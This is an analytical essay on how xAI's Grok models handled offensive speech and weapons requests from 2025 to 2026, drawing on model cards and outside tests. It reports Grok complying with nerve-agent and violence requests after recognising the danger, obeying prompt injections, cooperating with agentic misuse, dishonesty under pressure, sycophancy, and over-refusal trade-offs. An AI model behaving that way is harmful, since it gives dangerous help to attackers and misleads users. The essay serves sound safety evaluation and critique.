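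Training is harder to assess, because outsiders don't know how much the models have in common. Fortune (2025) described Grok 3 as an advance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and Grok 4 as an advance in reasoning. A LessWrong commenter guessed from a launch slide and the models' identical prices that both might be built on the same pretrained model. Even if that is right, developers usually teach tone and refusals in later stages, and xAI has not said whether the two models shared those stages.

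In the parts of the reasoning that the tester reported, Grok identified the requests as dangerous and then complied, without expressing contempt for rules or pleasure in the harm. This looks more like an over-obedient assistant than a provocateur. The results are still compatible with a learned persona of someone who doesn't care about rules, but weak refusal training would produce the same behavior without any persona.

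Both failures could come from giving too much weight to what the user wanted. According to xAI, the Grok on X joined users in hate speech because it put engaging them first. Grok 4 answered a user's questions about weapons chemistry despite recognizing the risk. The fault would then be in how xAI balanced helpfulness against refusal, and a polite chatbot could have it too.

Ian Bicking argued that a prompt could not have pushed other companies' models so far, which would place the weakness in Grok itself. Some later evidence supports him. Hadas Gold of CNN tried antisemitic prompts on paid versions of Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT and got Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone", according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. It took her some trying, but as an ordinary user she had no access to xAI's instructions, so Grok did not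 need the three lines to respond this way. The ADL tested six models between August and October 2025 and gave Grok the lowest overall score, 21, against 31 for Meta's Llama, 57 for ChatGPT and 80 for Anthropic's Claude, as The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026) reported. However, that index measures how well models detect antisemitism, anti-Zionism and extremism, not how well they resist an instruction to join in.

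Bicking's point is not universally true. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* notes that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots have also produced antisemitic output, and that researchers still find ways around the safeguards against it. Claude is a more striking counterexample. Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher quoted by Zvi, reported that many models complied with harmful requests when a prompt from an unrelated experiment named the Sinaloa Cartel as their creator instead of Anthropic, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied every time. The rest of the prompt was unusual, so the name alone may not have caused this. Still, Anthropic, which has a much better safety record than xAI, had a model whose refusals depended heavily on the prompt.

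Bicking is therefore probably right about the degree of the problem. xAI's three lines look mild next to an invented drug cartel, yet they were enough to make Grok praise Hitler. Better-trained models would likely have withstood them, though nobody has published a test of the same lines in rival models. His explanation also favours neglect over spillover as the cause, because generally careless training would account for both July failures.

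Sarah Constantin, whom Zvi also quotes, warned against concluding too quickly that xAI was careless. She wrote that perhaps nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't behave surprisingly when users push it, and that both explanations could be true. If the problem is partly unsolved, a prompt about tone might affect refusals in ways that even a careful developer would miss.

While Grok was posting about Hitler that week, users on X also prompted it to describe how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and hurt him, according to Know Your Meme. Stancil called the posts "violent fantasies" and threatened to sue. They come closer to showing spillover than the nerve-agent answers do, because they came from the bot on X at around the time of the faulty update, and help with breaking into a named person's house is help with an attack. xAI had conceded that the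 instruction to follow a user's tone stopped Grok from refusing "unsavory requests". If that instruction also produced the Stancil posts, they are a case of spillover from a prompt. But the posts might have been abusive fiction with no practical use, or Grok might have written them without the three lines. xAI could have tested the latter by running its ablations on those requests too. It listed hate speech and "unethical or controversial opinions" as effects, but did not mention help with violence.

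## August to November 2025: xAI adds weapons safeguards and states a refusal policy

On 20 August 2025, xAI published a model card for Grok 4, which it had released six weeks earlier, and the final version of its overdue risk policy. In the card, xAI conceded that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It did not say whether that included the July version of Grok 4, which had given a tester instructions for nerve agents. The new policy, unlike the February draft, covered models that people were already using. The two documents describe three layers of safeguards against misuse, none of which restricts rude or partisan speech.

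### The refusal policy, the prompt and the filters

In the Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) sets a minimum standard called the "basic refusal policy", under which it trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), released six days later with a programming model, lists twelve forbidden activities, including terrorism, hacking, making explosives, and creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list doesn't include hate speech, insults or political opinions, so a model could follow the policy and still be offensive. xAI repeated its definition of the policy word for word in the framework that replaced this one at the end of December.

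The Grok 4 card mentions safety training without describing it. xAI mostly credits the second layer, the system prompt, which contained the refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. In July, Grok 4 had written that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. According to xAI, with the policy in the prompt, the model's reasoning led it to refuse and made it more precise about which requests to refuse.

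The prompt that pre63 posted is probably this one or a close variant, because its list of forbidden activities matches xAI's published list almost entry by entry. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse to the prompt in late August and published them later. If so, the prompt probably contained no written ban when Grok 4 answered the tester in July.

The copy gives the safety instructions priority over everything else and tells Grok to ignore later attempts to change them. It warns Grok about users who invent an "uncensored" persona for it to play. But it allows dark and violent themes in fictional adult sexual content, and stories about chemical warfare. xAI evidently worried that users could get around the weapons ban with a persona. That concern is close to the persona explanation, though a role that a user proposes in one conversation differs from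 a character that a model has learned in training.

The third layer consists of filters for biological and chemical weapons. According to xAI, these are AI-powered programs that watch conversations for narrow topics and return a brief refusal when they find one. The framework names five critical steps on which Grok should not give detailed information or substantial help:

- planning a weapon
- getting round controls on restricted supplies and equipment
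- acquiring or producing listed pathogens and chemicals
- understanding how to alter a pathogen's dangerous traits
- carrying out certain laboratory methods

xAI chose these steps with specialists from organisations including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute.

The filters respond to the subject of a conversation, not the user's apparent intent. This addresses the main weakness of the refusal policy, which could allow an answer to someone who plans a poisoning but asks politely and gives no reason. xAI had no such filter for cyberattacks and relied on the refusal policy alone, because it judged that its models were still worse than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. It also had no filter for nuclear or radiological weapons, arguing that governments keep the important information secret and control the materials.

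xAI also kept the February draft's exception for information that anyone can easily find, including through a web search. The five steps make this exception less troubling for biology and chemistry, since they at least name the kinds of help that xAI wants to withhold. The framework doesn't explain which rule wins when detailed help with one of the steps is already on the web.

### Near-perfect scores with no baseline

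To test the safeguards, xAI wrote requests that showed clear intent to commit a range of crimes and translated them, producing thousands of requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. Another model judged whether Grok 4 had refused each one. xAI then repeated the test with jailbreaks in either the user's message or the system prompt.

The answer rate, the share of these criminal requests that Grok answered when it should have refused, rounded to 0% without jailbreaks and was 0% or 1% with them. Grok 4 did worse when it had software tools than in conversation. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks that use such tools, its answer rate was 14% without any jailbreak.

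In November xAI disclosed that, because of a settings error, the refusal test results in its earlier model cards covered only the English requests. If xAI had translated every request into all the other languages, the August figures left out five-sixths of the test.

xAI also omits a more basic figure, Grok 4's answer rate without the safeguards. The company writes that the prompt made the model refuse "far more" harmful requests, but doesn't say how many more. If the model had answered 60% of the requests before xAI added the policy to its prompt, the prompt would account for most of the refusals, and the model without it would be almost as willing to help as testers had found it in July. If the earlier rate had been 3%, the model would already have refused nearly everything, and the prompt would have added little. The published figures are compatible with either case.

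xAI could have measured this, because it removed the safeguards for a different set of tests, which measured dangerous knowledge. Without them Grok 4 scored 60% on the practical virology test named in the February draft, far above the experts' score. The card therefore contains figures for what the unprotected model knew, but none for what it would agree to do.

In July, the security company SplxAI attacked Grok 4 with no system prompt and gave it a safety score of 0.42%, against 18% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Grok 4 also obeyed hostile instructions in more than 99% of prompt-injection attacks, which slip commands into the material a model reads. The safety score comes from deliberate attacks on many kinds of safeguard, so it doesn't measure how often Grok 4 answers weapons questions, and a security vendor has some interest in alarming results.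 But it suggests that Grok 4 had very little resistance of its own when xAI released it.

That is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim, already made in the August framework, that its models naturally tend to refuse malicious requests. Training for an edgy manner could have weakened such a tendency, which would be spillover, but ordinary training to be as helpful as possible could also have weakened it. xAI doesn't discuss the conflict.

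### Grok still answers a question about sarin

The most detailed criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the blog AI Lab Watch. He wrote that roughly a week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent. It had stopped complying by the time he published his criticism. Based on some quick tests, he thought xAI was now blocking certain words and that the model sometimes refused on its own.

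He couldn't reconcile the earlier answer with a near-zero answer rate, and suggested that xAI's test might contain only requests that openly state a wish to do harm. xAI's description of the test, which emphasizes "clear intent", supports his guess. The sarin request gave no motive, so a model could refuse every request in such a test and still answer that one.

Even so, one of the filters should have stopped that request whatever the user's intent, because xAI's framework forbids detailed help with producing chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and Schedule 1 includes sarin. The sarin case therefore doesn't fit a possibility that Stein-Perlman allows in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, that xAI made its safeguards narrow on purpose and they work well within those limits. Either the filter failed or xAI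 had not yet put it fully into operation.

His other objections concern how the company would know whether its safeguards worked. In the framework, xAI promises to release a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI doesn't specify whether the limit covers jailbreaks, and it did not announce whether Grok 4 had met it. It also doesn't mention red-teaming, in which people look for ways to defeat the safeguards. Stein-Perlman argues that a low average success rate on a fixed list of attacks gives little protection, because a user who finds one jailbreak that always works can keep using it. He also found no plan for detecting and responding to new attacks.

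xAI broke another of the framework's limits within a week. It had promised not to release a model that was dishonest in half or more of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, but it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest in 71.9% of them. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach, and argued that the result wasn't a serious concern for a model that people would use mainly for programming. Honesty under pressure has little to do with weapons, but the breach is a reason not to assume that xAI will keep to the weapons limit just because it wrote it down.

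Stein-Perlman also noticed that xAI had quietly changed the Grok 4 card a day or two after publishing it. The AI Lab Watch post preserves a deleted paragraph about tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, xAI wrote that the institute had found that without safeguards, Grok 4, like other leading models, posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. xAI has not explained the deletion, so the paragraph may be unreliable. If it was accurate, Grok 4's capability was not unusual for its time, and Grok differed from its rivals in how readily it provided dangerous information.

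A week after first publishing the criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement from anyone else. xAI was not the only company that was vague about its filters. He thought Google DeepMind, whose chatbot is not considered edgy, had disclosed almost nothing about its own, while Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence for theirs. xAI's framework also did little for its standing with outside graders in the longer run. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of developers and received a failing grade.

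### From the prompt into training

xAI described two more models before the end of November. Grok 4 Fast was a cheaper version of Grok 4, and Grok 4.1 was an update that xAI promoted for more natural conversation. In the table, where a cell has two figures, the first is for the model when it reasons before answering and the second for the model when it answers directly.

| | Grok 4 (August) | Grok 4 Fast (September) | Grok 4.1 (November) |
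|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Mentioned but not described | Examples of correct refusals | Examples of good answers to harmful and benign requests |
| System prompt | Contains the refusal policy | Contains the refusal policy | In place during tests; role not described |
| Languages in the reported refusal test | English | English | Six |
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0%, 0% | 7%, 5% |
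| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0–1% | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | 0%, 1% | 2%, 0% |
| AgentHarm tasks answered | 14% | 8%, 10% | 14%, 4% |
| Political bias, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.79, 0.89 | Not reported |

In September xAI began to say that it trained Grok to refuse some requests. It trained Grok 4 Fast on demonstrations of correct refusals, but still put its refusal policy in a safety prompt at the start of every conversation. Software developers could add their own instructions after that prompt.

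Grok 4 Fast refused practically everything in the test even when it responded without reasoning first. This casts doubt on xAI's explanation, which it repeated for this model, that the model refuses well because it reasons through the policy. The training examples may have made the reasoning unnecessary, or a bare instruction in the prompt may have been enough. The requests may also have been so openly criminal that any model with a refusal policy in its prompt would have passed.

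With Grok 4.1, xAI shifted its emphasis further towards training. It says it implements the refusal policy through training demonstrations and uses input filters as an additional measure. It made a similar change for honesty, which in August it had handled mainly through prompt instructions.

The rise from 0% to 7% doesn't show that Grok 4.1 was less safe, because this was the first time xAI had reported the test in all six languages. xAI warns that the figures are not comparable. Oddly, Grok 4.1 seems to refuse more often when somebody tries to jailbreak it. This is probably because xAI measured whether a jailbreak made the model answer requests it would otherwise have refused, so requests it would have answered without a jailbreak may not count.

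xAI also published the first figures for its filters. The new filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge and practically none for chemistry. When the requests included a prompt injection it missed 20% and 12%. On plain requests, then, the filter alone was within the framework's limit of 1 in 20, but under attack it was well outside it. A request that gets past the filter still has to get past the model, so the whole system would have answered fewer. xAI gave no combined figure.

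The Grok 4.1 card also provides slight evidence against the idea that Grok's failures in July came from a habit of pleasing the user. xAI measured sycophancy by having a user suggest a wrong answer to a factual question and checking whether the model agreed. Grok 4.1 agreed slightly more often when it answered directly (23%) than when it reasoned first (19%), but it was also less willing to help with harmful requests when it answered directly, especially on AgentHarm. The evidence is only slight because the direct and reasoning versions differ in other ways, and agreeing that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen is very different from helping with a crime.

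### Political balance as a safety measure

xAI also treated political bias as a safety issue. In its August card, it listed bias with lying and sycophancy among the tendencies that might make a model hard to control. It also said that because Grok answers people on X, a consistent slant could affect public debate. The company presents this work as part of building "truth-seeking" models, the phrase Musk had used to promote Grok.

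xAI's test used pairs of questions that differed only in which side they put first, such as "Are conservatives more violent than liberals" and "Are liberals more violent than conservatives". An even-handed model should answer both in much the same way. xAI was looking for what it calls soft bias, where two answers contain the same facts but one is more forceful, has fewer qualifications or uses stronger moral language. Another model compared the answers and gave each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. xAI says that its system prompt had sharply reduced the bias, but again publishes no figure for the model without the prompt.

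This test measures balance rather than offensiveness, so a model that insulted liberals and conservatives equally would get a perfect score. xAI published the Grok 4 card only six weeks after Grok praised Hitler on X, but the card doesn't measure hate speech or over-refusal. xAI says reasoning helped Grok 4 refuse only requests that showed harmful intent. That would be evidence that xAI had tightened one limit without tightening the other, but the card gives no figure for how often the model refused legitimate or merely controversial questions. The cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 don't give one either.

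Grok 4 Fast did far worse than Grok 4 on political bias, averaging 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. If the judge used only the three possible scores, an average of 0.79 means it found significant bias in at least 58% of the pairs. xAI doesn't comment on the increase, but it describes the questions a little differently from before, so it may have changed the test. Two months later, the Grok 4.1 card had no result for political bias.

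Over the same month, the rate at which Grok answered criminal requests stayed at about zero. This suggests that its political answers became much more slanted without weakening its refusals, as one would expect if the two were independent. But the test was easy and the prompt included a refusal policy, so a small weakening would probably not have changed the rate.

### The weapons ban joins the permission to offend

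The order in which xAI changed Grok 4's prompt is better evidence. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that in July the prompt already allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. At that time, the model was giving out instructions for nerve agents. The copy that pre63 posted, last updated in December, contains the same permission beneath a long list of forbidden activities, so xAI apparently added the ban without having to withdraw the permission. If xAI's tests are even roughly right, Grok then refused most openly criminal requests while still under instructions not to lecture people who asked for something edgy.

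A product can therefore combine permissive speech with strict rules on weapons, at least against direct requests. This rules out the strongest version of spillover, in which permission to offend would defeat any ban on dangerous help. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of training, because a filter works equally well whether the model behind it would have refused or complied. The instructions in the prompt do depend on the model, but mainly on how readily it follows instructions, and Grok readily followed even bad ones. If training Grok to be edgy had weakened its own refusals, the filter and the prompt could have hidden the change.

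Grok 4.1 comes closer to a test of training, because the demonstrations changed the model itself. But xAI tested it with its normal system prompt, so the results don't separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. xAI also didn't measure how crude or provocative Grok 4.1 was, so even a perfect refusal score could come from a model that had become more polite.

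## December 2025 to late 2026: sexualised images and stricter weapons refusals

At the start of this period, Grok's image tool made sexual pictures of people who had not agreed to them. According to xAI's own figures, Grok was refusing almost every plain request for weapons help by August 2026.

### Sexual images of real people

In the last days of December 2025, X users began replying to strangers' photographs and asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok's account often posted the altered picture in the same public thread. The targets were usually women, and could be people who had never used Grok.

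xAI had been selling permissive content as a feature. Some time after the MechaHitler posts it introduced a "spicy mode", and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, later listed that mode as a risk when it offered its shares to the public. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes the warning that "these modes may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". In its assessment of January 2026, Common Sense Media gave Grok an overall risk level of "Unacceptable". Apple's app store rated the mobile app as suitable from the age of 13.

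The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, made the best-known estimate of the scale. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. A sample of that size should give the overall share of sexualised pictures to within a percentage point. The figure for children must rest on only about a hundred pictures in the sample, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

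The definition of a sexualised image is a bigger problem than the sampling. The group counted people in swimwear and underwear and didn't look at what users had asked for, so its estimate doesn't show how many images were altered photographs of real people. The New York Times counted more conservatively and still arrived at about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

On 9 January xAI limited image-making through Grok's X account to paying subscribers, but did not restrict what they could request. Less than a week later, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reporters could still get similar pictures from the separate Grok app afterwards.

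In this case, allowing sexualised images harmed people directly. A tool that makes such images of invented people will also make them of real people unless something checks who is in the photograph. xAI deliberately allowed sexualised images but restricted those of real people too late, which explains what happened without any link to Grok's other refusals.

The episode is therefore weak evidence about how Grok handles weapons questions. The pictures also came from a different system. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 describes image generation as a separate tool, Grok Imagine, which the text model can call. The image tool could have had no limits while the text model refused every question about nerve agents.

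### A framework written for mass casualties

xAI's new risk policy carries the date 30 December 2025, when the requests on X had already begun. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company presents Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure, because xAI can watch what Grok posts there and respond rapidly to risks. Its first restriction on the images came ten days later.

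The framework's rules on malicious use cover weapons, large-scale violence and major cyberattacks, but not sexual images. xAI wrote the framework to comply with a California law on frontier AI and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The February 2025 draft had focused on events that would kill more than 100 people.

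Most of the framework's substance was unchanged from August, including the restricted steps towards biological and chemical weapons and the limit on answering restricted questions. The framework is inconsistent on cyberattacks. xAI still writes that it relies only on its basic refusal policy for them, but it also lists filters against "cyberterrorism" among the safeguards it continues to design and deploy. By the following July, it was describing separate input controls for cyber requests.

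### Grok 4.20 refuses in conversation but not always as an agent

xAI published its card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April 2026. Its aim of refusing criminal requests without over-refusing controversial ones is the nearest xAI has come to writing both limits into one training goal. The aim covers any clear intent to break the law, so it is a little wider than the August policy, which covered only crimes that risked severe harm to others.

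To meet this aim, xAI used both harmless and harmful requests in reinforcement learning, so the model could lose reward for refusing a legitimate question as well as for helping a criminal. For some subjects, which it doesn't name, xAI also borrowed a technique called safe completion, which judges the safety of the answer as well as the request. A model trained this way can explain in general terms why a chemical is poisonous without explaining how to make it. xAI also had Grok generate attacks on itself, then trained it to resist them.

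xAI reports that in conversation the underlying model answered 0% of the harmful requests in the company's own multilingual test, and 1% or 2% when a jailbreak accompanied the user's message. The input filter for chemistry and biology was an additional layer, so these figures come closer to measuring the model alone than xAI's later ones do. xAI doesn't say which system prompt it used.

Grok 4.20 did much worse when it had tools and a job to carry out. Without a jailbreak, it complied with 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks in AgentHarm, against 14% for Grok 4 the previous August. The tasks include fraud, cybercrime and harassment, so the figure isn't a compliance rate for weapons requests. xAI said that the model refused most of the tasks and that the company would explore further measures, such as real-time monitoring.

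For its automated misuse audit, xAI used a tool it built on Petri 2.0, an existing program. Staff wrote short scenarios by hand, and the tool expanded them into detailed situations that put pressure on the model.

| Cooperation with misuse in xAI's audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conversation | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| In multi-step tasks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| In multi-step tasks, with a system prompt that encourages misuse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

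The gap between 0% in the refusal test and 14% in the audit's conversations is a reason for caution about all of xAI's refusal rates. The refusal test uses a single message, while in the audit another system builds a situation around the request and keeps pushing. A model can pass the refusal test by recognizing the usual wording of a criminal request, but that helps less when the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

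The last row shows that a model that follows system prompts closely can be easier to misuse. System prompts normally come from companies that have built products on the model, so developers train models to give these prompts a lot of weight. A prompt that encourages misuse therefore conflicts with the model's refusal training. Such a prompt nearly doubled the rate for Grok 4.20, the more obedient model. It made no difference to Grok 4, perhaps because that model only half follows system prompts and so carries on refusing as before.

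Better instruction-following can also make a model safer, if the instructions are good. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and xAI suggests that better instruction-following may be the reason. It would make a safety prompt more effective too. But it also makes the model's behaviour depend more on whoever writes the instructions, and where outside developers can write their own, that risk outweighs the benefit.

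This result is not evidence of spillover, because the audit's prompt asked for misuse. To test for spillover, xAI would have to repeat the audit with a prompt that only told Grok to be crude or politically incorrect, and it has published no such test. The result makes that test more worthwhile, because in July 2025 three lines about tone and engagement were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, and a model that follows its prompt more faithfully might go further in response to such lines.

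Another possibility is that a friendlier manner, rather than an edgier one, made Grok 4.1 more willing to give dangerous help. xAI had promoted the model for its more natural conversation, and in the audit it cooperated with misuse more often than Grok 4 in both ordinary conditions. It also went along with users' persistent delusions in 8% of scenarios, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 2% for Grok 4.20. xAI links the later improvement on delusions to training against sycophancy. Excessive agreeableness might also explain the misuse figures, but the three models differ in too many other respects to confirm this.

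### A work model with nearly complete weapons refusals

xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company pitched it as a tool for programming and office work more than as a chatbot for consumers, though Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking". At launch it was available to software developers, in programming tools and in add-ins for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. xAI planned to bring it to the consumer apps and to X later, and repeated that plan for Grok 4.6 in August.

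The strictest weapons refusals xAI has reported are for a model it first sold to people writing code and spreadsheets, so the results don't show that the same model, in the same product, also made jokes that other chatbots refuse to make.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that, with every safeguard switched on, Grok refused 97.9% of dangerous requests about biology, 96.7% about chemistry and 97.9% about radiological and nuclear weapons. Across all kinds of harmful requests, it answered 1.1%. A month later, SpaceXAI published a card for Grok 4.6 with results for both models.

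| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear requests refused (run by Scale AI) | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Harmful requests of all kinds answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Requests answered under standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT requests answered | 1.5% | 3.9% |
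| Self-harm conversations handled wrongly | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Riskiest dual-use biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |

The general test had become harder since August 2025, at least in its design. xAI now says its requests range from clear to well-hidden intent, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's objection to the original test. Answering about 1% of these mixed requests is a better result than answering 0% of requests with clear intent, so the change from Grok 4.20 is not evidence of a decline.

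The perfect scores for biology and chemistry are less informative than they look because xAI reports results only for the dangerous questions in each test set, not the harmless ones. A system that refused every question containing the word "virus" could also score 100%. xAI says elsewhere that it treats refusing routine biology as an equally serious risk, but without the results for harmless questions, readers can't tell whether Grok avoids it.

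The improvement was also greatest on tests that xAI wrote itself. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, measured no change on radiological and nuclear questions. On StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, Grok 4.6 answered more than twice as many as Grok 4.5, though the rate is still low. A developer that repeatedly tests against its own collection of jailbreaks will tend to get better at resisting those jailbreaks. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and hacking requests, but did not list the original figures in the changelog.

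Neither card includes AgentHarm or the misuse audit, the two evaluations on which Grok 4.20 had its worst results. Both measure how the model behaves when it carries out a task rather than just answering a question, which is the kind of work xAI built Grok 4.5 and 4.6 to do. The jailbreak test for Grok 4.5 still included attacks in the system prompt, but its figures are not comparable with the 32% for Grok 4.20.

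Almost all of these rates describe the combined effect of the model, its instructions and any filters. The last row of the table may be an exception. SpaceXAI writes that it ran the biology and chemistry tests in that part of the card without production safeguards unless stated otherwise, and it doesn't state otherwise for this test. If the safeguards were off, the model refused about nine in ten of the riskiest requests without help from a filter. That would be a high rate, and a rare measurement of the model's own refusals. But this would be an odd test to run without safeguards, so the company may have left them on and forgotten to say so.

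xAI has been careless about this distinction before. In the edition of the Grok 4.5 card dated 14 July, it describes a test of hazardous knowledge as running under the normal safeguards. In another edition of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it gives the same scores and writes that the tests ran without any safeguards.

Grok's knowledge had grown in the meantime, with scores on the practical virology test rising from 54% for Grok 4.20 to 65.5% for Grok 4.5 and 67.4% for Grok 4.6. A harmful request that got little useful information from Grok in 2025 could therefore get more in 2026, and a low answer rate has to be weighed against the greater risk from each answer.

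### LatchBio tests tasks that hide the danger

The most useful outside evidence comes from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark, which combines 61 routine tasks from published research with 46 fictional tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. The hazard may be in the data rather than the words, as when a file has a misleading label or a viral genome arrives in fragments.

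*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by LatchBio, describes a much harder test than asking for a recipe. The company tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its files and tools. They refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous tasks, and between 7% and 74% of the routine ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards, which means that their refusals depended more on a task's vocabulary than on its danger.

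Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, according to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026). LatchBio confirms in its own account that Grok was the only model above 50% on both, whichever harness it used. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two rates (twice their product divided by their sum), which is about 62% for Grok. This score is low when either rate is low, so a model that refused 90% of hazardous tasks but completed only 20% of routine ones would get 33%, and one that refused everything would get zero.

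xAI goes too far when it adds that Grok refuses dangerous tasks more reliably than any other system LatchBio tested. One of the combinations in the earlier round had refused 62% of them, slightly more than Grok. The better-supported claim is that Grok refused nearly as many hazards as the most cautious systems without giving up so much ordinary work. For a company that says it wants to avoid both dangerous help and over-refusal, that is the more relevant achievement anyway.

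Even so, Grok failed to refuse about two hazardous tasks in five. It may not have given effective help each time, since it could have attempted a task and got it wrong. The result is consistent with xAI's 100% because xAI mostly measured whether Grok refuses recognizably dangerous requests, while LatchBio measured whether Grok detects that a normal-looking task is dangerous.

The difference between recognizing a dangerous request and refusing it matters for spillover. In July 2025, Grok 4 could recognize such requests but was still willing to help. A crude or rule-breaking persona would presumably also make the model more willing to help rather than less able to recognize danger. LatchBio's overall percentage combines recognition and refusal, so its examples are more informative. In those examples, Grok worked out that one set of anonymized files concerned a design for escaping immunity,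 noticed that a cover story didn't match the attached data, and declined to help once it had recognized the danger.

LatchBio also reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model rather than from blocks in the system around it, while the other models it analyzed relied overwhelmingly on such blocks. This is the best evidence from outside xAI that the company had by then made the model itself refuse weapons requests. But those refusals could have come from either training or xAI's standing instructions, since both would look like the model's own.

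Two details call for some caution. LatchBio tested the version of Grok 4.6 that xAI was serving at the time and found it much better than earlier versions of the same model, so xAI had evidently changed the model's behaviour without changing its name. LatchBio had also published results and sample runs after its first round, so xAI could have trained for this style of task. There is no evidence that it did, but a test with new kinds of disguise would be more convincing than another run of the same 107 tasks.

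### Grok 4.7, and a gap on the speech side

xAI launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 with a new base model, the result of the first phase of training. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, relays the company's claim of record results on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench. The second of these is xAI's own test of hacking requests, on which Grok 4.6 had complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. If the LatchBio result holds up, xAI managed to keep or rebuild its weapons refusals on a new foundation, which would make the improvement less likely to be an accident of one model.

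There is much less evidence on offensive speech. xAI's cards for Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 contain no measure of slurs, insults or willingness to joke about a forbidden subject. The closest is a test of political slant, in which xAI found bias in 20.4% of Grok 4.5's answers. xAI left that test out of the Grok 4.6 card, and had left an earlier version out of the Grok 4.1 card. It still describes system prompts that steer Grok towards truth-seeking and away from over-refusal, so its stated policy on speech has not tightened. Its figures can't show whether the models became more polite in practice.

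A later release may not help with this. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 was still in training and that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning the examples that teach it to follow instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He claimed its evaluation results were improving but gave no scores.

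## Do other developers' models loosen one limit without the other?

Outside testers have compared how freely Grok and other companies' models discuss divisive subjects. If loosening limits on speech also loosened limits on weapons help, the models most willing to write contentious material would tend to give the most dangerous help. Published rankings only partly support this, and the result depends on how speech is measured. A few developers have changed one limit and left the other alone, and those cases provide better evidence.

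### One score for contentious speech and another for dangerous help

SpeechMap is a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious things, such as a passionate speech for permanently taking the vote away from felons. A pseudonymous developer called xlr8harder runs it, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Another model marks each answer as complete, evasive or a denial, and the score is the share marked complete. dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* reported that Grok 3 was the most permissive model in April 2025, at 96.2%. Grok 4 later reached 98%, and in the same update Mistral 3 Large, from the French developer Mistral AI, scored slightly higher, at 98.1%.

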